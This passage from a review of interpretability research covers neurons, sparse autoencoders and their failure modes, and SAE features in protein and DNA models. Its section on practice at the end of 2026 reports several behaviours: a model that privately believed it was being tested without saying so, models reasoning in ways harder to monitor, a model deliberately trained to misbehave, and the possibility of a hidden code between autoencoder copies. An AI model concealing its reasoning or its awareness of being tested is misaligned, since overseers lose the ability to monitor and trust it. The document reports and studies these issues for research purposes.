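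Neurons have also been useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

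### Where the accounts conflict

The results are easy to confuse because each one counts something different.

| Work | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Positive and negative sides of neurons | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons, by how other neurons drive and use them | Most have one mode or one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | Individual cases of a neuron adding to the output | About 1% or fewer add two unrelated concepts at once |

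The John neuron has several kinds of input and one kind of output, so it counts as mixed by the older method and clean by the newer one. Both descriptions are true, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. Explaining why a model wrote "John" requires knowing the neuron's output. Someone looking for a neuron that detects password cracking needs to know the inputs, and would find this one unreliable because it also responds to other inputs.

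The 1 per cent figure is also consistent with Turner and colleagues' claim that a neuron contributes to several features depending on context. A neuron can add a single concept that later layers use for different purposes, just as "John" can complete a sentence about software or the Bible.

Researchers disagree about why different things share a neuron. Superposition predicts arbitrary combinations, while Cammarata expects related ones. Counting the neurons with one main function cannot settle this, because the answer depends on the neurons with more than one.

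Another weakness is that "one main job" allows for a second job that hardly ever occurs in the text used for the audit. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that training did not cover. A neuron's rare job might matter most in those situations.

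### Telling a mixture from a poor description

If a neuron responds to two kinds of text that seem unrelated, researchers can switch it off while the model processes each kind and see how the model's predictions change.

| Effect in A | Effect in B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "John" becomes less likely | "John" becomes less likely | One job, badly described |
| "John" becomes less likely | Verb endings get worse | A real mixture |
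| "John" becomes less likely | No change | The model may not use the response to B |

The last row needs careful interpretation because a model often stores a fact across many neurons, and others may make up for the missing one. Researchers should therefore also switch off groups of neurons that do similar work. They can also copy the neuron's activity from A into B. If the neuron has one job, its activity should push the output in the same direction in both.

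A description that unites two seemingly unrelated things should also predict the neuron's responses to new inputs. If the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, a plain drawing of a V should activate it, while a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. Without such a test the explanation is weak, because people can find something in common between almost any two things.

Retraining the network from different random starting weights would test superposition more directly. If the combinations are arbitrary, cats should share a neuron with cars in one network and with something else in the next. If the neuron responds to both because of the V shape, cats and cars should keep sharing a neuron across networks.

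inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. Such a study could include a control for the word "related". Raters would see pairs of jobs that share a neuron, mixed with pairs taken at random from different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they judged the random pairs to be related almost as often, the finding that most shared jobs are related would mean very little.

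## Features extracted from language models by sparse autoencoders

Many researchers switched from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are themselves fitted models. Their candidate features, called latents, therefore need the same checks as any other opaque component. A latent may correspond to something the language model uses or may result only from the SAE's training, and in either case its label may be wrong.

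### How researchers fit an SAE and label its latents

Let x be the list of numbers that a language model holds for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant list, the same for every token. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ, a list as long as x that also stays the same. The number fᵢ is how active the latent is on this token. It can't be negative, and for most latents it is zero. The SAE calculates it as

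fᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ belong to the latent, and σ is a function that turns negative or weak values into zero. There are many more latents than entries in x. A common size for Gemma 2 2B is 16,384.

Training adjusts b and all the directions, weights and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large number of tokens:

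‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and the SAE's approximation x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise doubling every dᵢ and halving every fᵢ would lower the penalty without changing x̂. Many newer SAEs instead penalize the number of active latents or keep only the k most active ones. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

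The penalty also influences what a single latent represents. Suppose a language model stores "red" and "square" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and a text mentions a red square. Two latents, one for each property, reconstruct x exactly with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them also reconstructs x exactly, but its activity is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. An SAE with spare latents will therefore achieve a lower loss with a separate latent for red squares, even if the language model does not represent the combination as a unit.

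Fitting an SAE gives each latent a direction but no meaning. An SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had about 34 million latents, far too many for people to read. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to have another language model write the descriptions, as it can for neurons. That model then uses each description to predict how active the latent will be in other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score. The score depends only on what activates the latent, so it can be high even if the model being studied doesn't use that direction.

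### Latents that are active much of the time

The sparsity penalty should make latents activate rarely, but some are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. These dense latents are hard to label because the passages that activate them seem to have little in common. Some researchers suspected they were by-products of training and added further penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

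1. They trained an SAE and picked out the latents that were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.
2. They set the language model's activity along those latents' directions to zero, then trained a new SAE on what remained.
3. For comparison, they removed the directions of an equal number of latents that were not dense, and trained a third SAE.

The second SAE had almost no dense latents, while the third still had many. If SAE training produced dense latents whatever the activity looked like, the second SAE should have developed new ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training the original SAEs for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

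This is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the language model's activity. One weakness is that the comparison matched the number of latents removed but not the amount of activity they carried, which may be much larger for dense ones. The test also treats the dense latents as a group, so it can't show that any one of them corresponds to a single thing in the model.

Many of these latents come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had such a partner. This is probably because fᵢ can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The line through both latents may then be real, while its division into two components is an artefact of the SAE's design.

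Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents track | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Mainly early layers |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion at that point in the text | Middle layers |
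| Nullspace | For some, how evenly the model spreads its bets on the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Principal component | The direction in which activity varies most | Many layers |

The evidence is best for the nullspace latents. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Only 0.4 per cent of the latents in the last-layer SAE lie substantially in these directions, but three-quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40 per cent of that SAE's dense latents.

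Such a direction can still affect the prediction indirectly, because the model rescales its activity to a standard size before producing an output. Suppose the useful part of the activity has length 3 and the seemingly useless part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling it to 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the seemingly useless part, the useful part would have length 1 after rescaling, and the model would be more confident. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of latents, the model did become more confident. The effect was much smaller when they also held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the rescaling caused it. Other nullspace latents had little effect when removed, so they may do something else.

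The context-binding latents are more puzzling. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activity towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to classify which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the classification was uncertain in only 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the second model's examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

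One explanation is that these directions work like registers that hold the current topic. Their meaning would then change from text to text, so no single label would be right. But a continuation usually resembles its own text more than other texts, which makes the first comparison easier for the judge. The latents might instead have one constant meaning that is too abstract for the labelling model to describe, which Sun and colleagues could not rule out.

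They explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Even the real latents may not match the quantities the model uses. The sparsity penalty helps to fix a latent's direction by favouring directions that are active less often. When several quantities are nearly always present, the penalty barely favours one direction over another, so the SAE can remix them much as a linear layer's hidden units can be remixed. For example, latents for the distance from the last full stop and from the last line break were hard to tell apart.

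### The part that the latents leave out

An SAE's sum never equals x exactly. The remainder, x − x̂, is also an opaque component, and researchers sometimes call it dark matter. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activity with an SAE's version, which leaves out this remainder, usually made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole computation would require SAEs at many layers, each with its own errors. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed that the losses were real but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

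Larger SAEs have smaller errors, but researchers at OpenAI found in 2024 that the error seemed to approach a floor above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what this error consists of. The researchers used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted formulas to 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

The error was far from random. In most layers, a weighted sum of the entries of x predicted between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. To predict the whole error vector, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B to make Bx as close as possible to x − x̂. Bx explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs systematically miss certain directions, which a better design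 might recover.

They call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as SAEs grew wider at a fixed level of sparsity, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If the nonlinear error stays constant at greater widths, adding latents will never remove it. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little.

The researchers also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, against 54 per cent for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. Even so, putting either kind of error back into the language model improved its predictions roughly in proportion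 to the error's size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

Nonlinear error doesn't show that the language model stores information in a nonlinear form. The list x is a linear function of itself, so anything nonlinear in x − x̂ must come from x̂, the SAE's own output. To test whether the SAE was choosing the activities fᵢ poorly, Engels and colleagues kept its directions and chose the activities with a slower, more careful method. This reduced the total unexplained variation by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear error may come from the directions, or from the assumption that a few of them are enough for every token.

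Later work on dense latents gives one reason to doubt that assumption. If a model always encodes quantities such as its position in a sentence, a method that penalizes every active latent will represent them poorly. Engels and colleagues had already suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for a few directions that are always active, and Sun and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025. Neither group measured how much of the dark matter such a channel would remove. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed dark matter among the documented failures of SAEs.

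### Different seeds and different sizes

When researchers retrained networks on modular addition, they found different waves because each network had learned different ones. Refitting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tests the tool more directly, because the language model stays the same and any difference must come from the SAE.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds. Older SAEs that penalize total activity were more stable across seeds than newer ones that keep the k most active latents, even at the same sparsity. Repeatability therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of method.

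The latents an SAE finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which showed that it had been missing information. Others could only replace existing latents, often as more specific versions of them. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first to see whether its latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein split into parts representing "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

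The Einstein latent resembles the latent for red squares. It describes the text correctly and shortens the sum, but the language model may have no separate unit for Einstein. These results also do not show that the three parts are the model's own units, because another SAE, with its own penalty and size, produced them.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the features it uses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE size that suits the task. Both are fair defences of SAEs as tools, since someone who wants to find text about chemistry can use a chemistry latent whether or not training with another seed would have produced it.

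A latent that appears in one SAE but not in another may still be accurate. One SAE might have one latent for French and one for legal writing, while a second SAE has one for French legal writing and one for all other French. All four labels could be correct. But a count of the model's features, or a conclusion that the model lacks a feature because no latent matches it, depends on which SAE the researcher used. Supporting either claim requires at least repeating the search with several seeds and sizes.

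### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

A latent could appear with every seed and still not reflect anything the language model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and the architectures of the Pythia models (70 million to about 7 billion parameters). In many settings, the latents got interpretability scores similar to those of latents from the trained models. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about as well.

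A network with random weights still receives real text, and it assigns every word a random list of numbers. The word "bank" therefore produces a recognizable pattern each time it appears, and an SAE can devote a latent to that pattern. The label "the word 'bank'" is accurate and predicts the latent's activity very well, but it describes the text and the network's random weights, not anything the network learned.

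The SAE itself may not need to learn much to score well. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and co-workers, who trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many results of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods, they found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, so some will pass a test by chance, just as some unrelated neurons will in a large recording. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for running so many tests.

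The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean a control model in which a full analysis still finds an explanation. In its simplest example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns of activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity, predicted this better than chance. Other groups had found that maps of the parts of an image that matter to a network can look plausible after its weights are randomized, and that some intervention-based methods can also produce explanations of random networks.

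Correcting for the number of tests removes the film-review correlations. Results that are much better than chance but little or no better than those from a random network are harder to judge. Suppose a probe finds a property with 80 per cent accuracy when guessing gives 50. If it reaches 75 per cent on the same network with random weights, training accounts for only 5 of the 30 points above chance.

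*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network. To test narrower questions, researchers can, for example, randomize a single block of layers or use a version of the model from early in training. These controls are easier to run than any available to a neuroscientist, who can't rebuild a brain with random connections.

According to the paper, however, false positives are an easier problem than ambiguity. An explanation that beats every control may still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, as happened with the networks that combine reorderings. More targeted interventions can reduce this ambiguity, although other pathways may compensate for whatever a researcher removes.

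Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that a random network is a control for the average score, which is weak evidence about any particular latent. Heap and colleagues' results don't show that a latent for insecure computer code, for example, is spurious, since a random network has no obvious way to group different examples of insecure code. The researchers also recommend measuring how abstract latents are as well as how predictable, which would distinguish such a latent from one that only responds to a word. But the interpretability score alone doesn't show that a latent is something the model learned.

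### When labels fail under steering

Steering, which means changing a latent's activity and watching the output, is a stronger test than predicting what activates the latent. In 2024 Anthropic set Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value. The model had been advising a user to walk to the grocery store down the street, but after the change it advised walking across the bridge. In another Anthropic study, raising a latent labelled "neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a test of social bias.

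Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They said that a latent represents a human concept only if it is reliably active when the concept appears in the text and changing it changes the concept's role in the output.

They did find latents with sensible labels, and they could steer the model with some of them. But the effects depended on the layer, how strongly they raised the latent and the topic of the text. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. The example in their title is a latent for coffee that is also active on coffins. The two words begin with the same letters, so the latent may partly respond to spelling. A labelling model that saw only passages about coffee could not detect this.

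Anthropic's researchers had themselves described automatic labels as hypotheses and warned that latents might have further meanings when only weakly active. Ronge and colleagues could not test Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights are not public, so they assumed that SAEs for a smaller model behave similarly. Their results are therefore better evidence about the method in general than about the latents Anthropic reported.

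Steering may also fail because the label is wrong, or because later layers hardly use the latent even though the label correctly describes what activates it. The neuron that promoted the word "John" had the same mismatch between what activated it and what it promoted. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, report that a latent's connections to later parts of the model help to predict whether steering with it will work. Researchers could use these connections to choose latents for steering in advance, but this would not correct a label such as "coffee".

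Setting a latent to five times its highest normal value takes it far outside the range the model encounters in use. Even if this steers the model successfully, the effect may differ from what the latent does at ordinary strength. Smaller changes, and removing the latent where it is naturally active, give more direct evidence about its usual role.

### Practice at the end of 2026

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since turned away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. It had earlier published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

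Anthropic's team, which had done much to popularize SAEs, followed with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) on 3 December 2026. For years the team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, and partial answers are needed more urgently because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

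SAEs remain in use. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) calls them a valuable tool and adapts them to whole turns of a conversation. But Anthropic has also developed tools that translate a model's activity directly into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second predicts the original activations from the description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The description replaces an SAE's latents, so no one has to label latents in a separate step.

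During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

Yet this tool is also a fitted model, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't directly reward true descriptions, just as rewarding an SAE for short sums doesn't directly reward it for finding real features. In principle, the two copies could learn to use a phrase as a private code for a pattern of activity that has little to do with the phrase's ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is evidence against such codes in general but doesn't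 guarantee that any particular description is correct.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors its models in everyday use with systems based on tools of this kind. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

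## Unlabelled features in protein and DNA models

A researcher who labels a language model's latent "coffee" has no reference work to check the label against. For proteins, biologists have something close to one, because they have spent decades recording which parts of which proteins bind metals, cut other proteins or cross a membrane. Networks that learn from protein sequences are not trained on these records, so researchers can compare an SAE's latents with them. If a latent is active where the records are blank, it may correspond to something the databases lack, or it may be wrong.

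### Comparing latents with a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and it usually folds into a shape that helps determine what it does. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. One such model, ESM-2, learned by predicting hidden amino acids, which made up about 15 per cent of each sequence. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so knowing one helps predict the other. A model can therefore learn something about shape from sequences alone.

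Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and holds 320 numbers for each amino acid at each layer. Each SAE had 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts have reviewed, and scored each pairing as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the latent that carry the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled amino acids that activate the latent, but Simon and Zou used the share of labelled regions in which it activates, because a latent can detect a region while activating on few of its amino acids. For example, one latent is active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else in the test proteins. Its precision is 1, but its ordinary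 recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Counting regions raises its recall and F1 to 1, since it activates in every such domain. This rule is sensible for finding regions, but a high score does not mean that the latent marks where a region begins and ends.

A match had to score above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set of 25,000. Simon and Zou applied the same test to individual neurons in ESM-2 and to SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

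| | SAE latents | Neurons | Latents from shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matches in one layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Kinds of label matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The SAEs trained on the shuffled model had hundreds of latents for particular amino acids but none for the biological labels. Similarly, an SAE on a random language model can have a latent for the word "bank". Because latents from random networks can score well on the usual interpretability measure, matching latents to a database is a stricter test.

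The SAE found 55 times as many matches as the neurons did, but it had 32 times as many components. Simon and Zou also rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and looked only for high values, so they would have missed any neuron that represents a feature with strongly negative values. They see the difference as strong evidence of superposition, but their "neurons" are entries in the residual stream, where even sceptics such as Linsefors expect superposition. The result therefore provides little evidence about the MLP neurons that Cammarata considers clean.

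Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of the latents. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three latents were active on this pattern. When the researchers increased the activation of these latents at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Increasing the activation of latents for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the same position. The researchers tested only a few short sequences, but the effect on a later position is good evidence that the model uses the three latents to represent the repeat.

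### One protein without a label

A label is often missing from a database because nobody has looked for the feature. For example, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that by 2025 a leading database of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms contained only about 350. If a latent is active on an unlabelled protein, the label may be missing or the activation may be a false positive. The latent may also respond to something broader than the label. Two latents that seemed to detect one family of barrel-shaped proteins, for instance, were also active on other barrel-shaped proteins.

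Simon and Zou's clearest case is a latent for the Nudix box, a short pattern that helps certain enzymes bind metal. The latent is active on a single amino acid in the pattern. All the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except B2GFH1. The sequence around the active position in B2GFH1 was very similar to the labelled examples, and the protein's entry in InterPro, which combines several other databases, referred to a Nudix motif. Simon and Zou concluded that B2GFH1 does have the motif and that Swiss-Prot lacked the label.

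That conclusion is probably correct, but it is not a discovery about the protein, because InterPro already listed the motif. InterPro does not confirm the motif's exact position, only that it is somewhere in the protein, and it assigns most such labels by comparing sequences rather than by laboratory tests. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked why the protein had no label, since biologists routinely use a program called BLAST to find similar proteins and copy their labels. The reviewers wrote that the latent would be more valuable if it found labels that such tools miss.

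Simon and Zou give two more examples, one of which has no outside confirmation.

| What activates the latent | What the database lacks | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nudix box | The motif in B2GFH1 | InterPro lists it |
| Part of a protein-cutting enzyme (peptidase S1) | The domain in one protein | InterPro lists it |
| Sites in enzymes that attach sugars | Where the sugar donor and magnesium bind | None yet |

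For the third, they inferred the binding sites from one protein with labels, and they say the prediction still needs to be validated. A biochemist could change the amino acids at the proposed site and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar donor.

Most latents are harder to check, because fewer than 20 per cent have a Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database entries of proteins that activated each of 1,200 latents and asked it to describe the latents. The descriptions had a median interpretability score of 0.72. But when Claude predicted how strongly a protein would activate a latent, it could also read that protein's entry. A description that named a family could therefore score well even if it was wrong about what the latent detects within the family.

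Newer projects have automated labelling further. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that AI agents described all 16,384 latents of an SAE for ESMC, a later model. *RumiFold* (2026) labels a latent only if it predicts the label on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size does. In an SAE for ESMC, 21.3 per cent of the active latents received a label, compared with 1.1 per cent for the untrained one. The two projects may have used different SAEs, but the gap between their labelling rates suggests that a description is weak evidence that a latent means anything specific.

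### Relatives, chance and selection

Even a latent that passes a strict test may detect ancestry instead of function. Suppose an ancient protein bound zinc and also had, at one position, the amino acid alanine, which served no function there. Its descendants inherited both traits. A latent that responds to the alanine will match the label "binds zinc" almost perfectly, but it will also be active on a descendant that can no longer bind zinc.

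A second set of proteins does not expose this mistake if it contains more descendants of the same ancestor. Simon and Zou divided their proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in both halves. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reduced the problem by grouping similar sequences and taking at most one protein from each group. The PREreview reviewers suggested a more direct test of whether the activity of a latent for a function changes on relatives that lack the function.

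*RumiFold* reports that most of its labelled latents detect a protein family or domain. According to MIT News, a 2025 study of protein models also found that family was among the properties latents most often encoded. Knowing a protein's family is useful because related proteins often have the same function. But a latent that detects a family adds little to a search for similar sequences, and it cannot show which amino acids are responsible for that function.

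Some matches could also arise by chance, as in the search for incongruent neurons, because comparing 10,240 latents with 433 labels takes 4.4 million comparisons per layer. But Simon and Zou set a strict rule for matches, and the shuffled model produced no biological matches, so few of theirs are probably due to chance.

Setlur and colleagues, who studied the same small model, corrected for the number of tests. They tested whether the shape of the protein around each amino acid predicts where a latent is active, and compared the result with 100 random shufflings of the active positions. In the fourth layer, 93 per cent of latents passed. But shape predicted 82 per cent of those poorly, scoring below 0.3 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and perfect prediction scores 1.

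The same gap appears in models of other biological data. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of 82,525 latents, 52.4 per cent had a statistically significant match in at least one of five databases, but the study found little sign of the rules by which genes control one another.

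Published examples can also make latents look more reliable than they are. Simon and Zou write that apparent false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but they don't say how many they examined or what share were real errors. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public website for browsing latents in DNA models, displays those that match known concepts and ranks them by accuracy, so visitors see the successes first. Estimating the failure rate would require checking every activation in a random sample of unlabelled ones.

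### A virus detector in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genome. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life, leaving out viruses that infect complex organisms. They then trained an SAE on one layer and searched for latents that were more active on stretches of DNA containing a known element than on other stretches. They found latents for genes, for the spaces between genes, and for DNA that codes for spirals and sheets in proteins. Others were active at the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns, the parts they cut out.

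The exon and intron latents also marked plausible gene structures in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is a new prediction, but an easy one, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals.

The most discussed latent, number 19746, responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the latent was active on known prophages and on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from invading viruses and store between repeated sequences. When Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA, the latent was still active. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorized viral sequences.

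The test rules out simple memorization of those spacers. But scrambled DNA does not come from a virus, so "viral DNA" is the wrong label for what activated the latent there. The latent was probably responding to the surrounding repeats.

The latent was also active in regions that geNomad, a standard program for finding viruses, had not marked. Some of these regions contained genes typical of prophages, such as those for integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a chromosome. Brixi and colleagues presented this as a way to find unknown biological systems. But other mobile pieces of DNA also carry integrase genes, so the genes alone do not show that the regions are prophages.

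Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), an independent group, then tested the latent on many more bacteria in *LAMBDA*, using 80 genomes with 386 known prophages. In some genomes the latent marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636 after they had smoothed and filtered its activity. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an older program, scored 0.794. The latent carries information about prophages, but geNomad is the better tool for finding them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2's training data may have included too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that the model may spread the signal over several components.

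The researchers also reviewed by hand the genes in all 305 candidate regions outside the known prophages, whereas the studies of latents had not checked every candidate. The regions came from classifiers built on several DNA models, and classifiers from at least two of the models had to flag each region.

| Judgement | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely prophage | 22 |
| Possible prophage | 92 |
| Weak signs of a prophage | 113 |
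| Other mobile or inserted DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely to be a prophage | 31 |

Only 7 per cent were likely prophages, although many of the others seem to be degraded or related elements. This shows how misleading it would be to publish only the best few candidates, since the 22 likely prophages would have looked impressive on their own. The 7 per cent figure does not apply directly to latent 19746.

The wording of the claims about Evo 2 became more careful between preprint and publication. The preprint's abstract says that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The abstract of the version published in Nature in 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, says that it learns "representations associated with biological features". The laboratory validation in the published abstract concerns DNA that Evo 2 generated, not the model's latents.

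### A candidate marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that examining a model had suggested a new medical test. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a DNA model called Pleiades on data that included such fragments, and used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of them patients. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a report on Goodfire's website, describes training an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and estimating each latent's influence on the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

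The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, to matter most. To test the new idea without Pleiades, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the 81 people. They then tested a simple classifier built from those 11 measures on 25 people from another study. The score below is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

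| Classifier based on | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The independent sample makes this stronger evidence than the match between a latent and a database. The people differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly how staff had handled their blood, so a quirk of the first study would be unlikely to help in the second. But with only 25 people, the interval for fragment length barely excludes guessing and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so length may not be the better marker. The researchers also tried six combinations of measures on the same 25 people, so the best score is probably somewhat too high.

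The classifier scored 0.51 on a set of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls. Goodfire suggests that the marker may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. The score could also mean that the classifier simply worked badly on a third data set.

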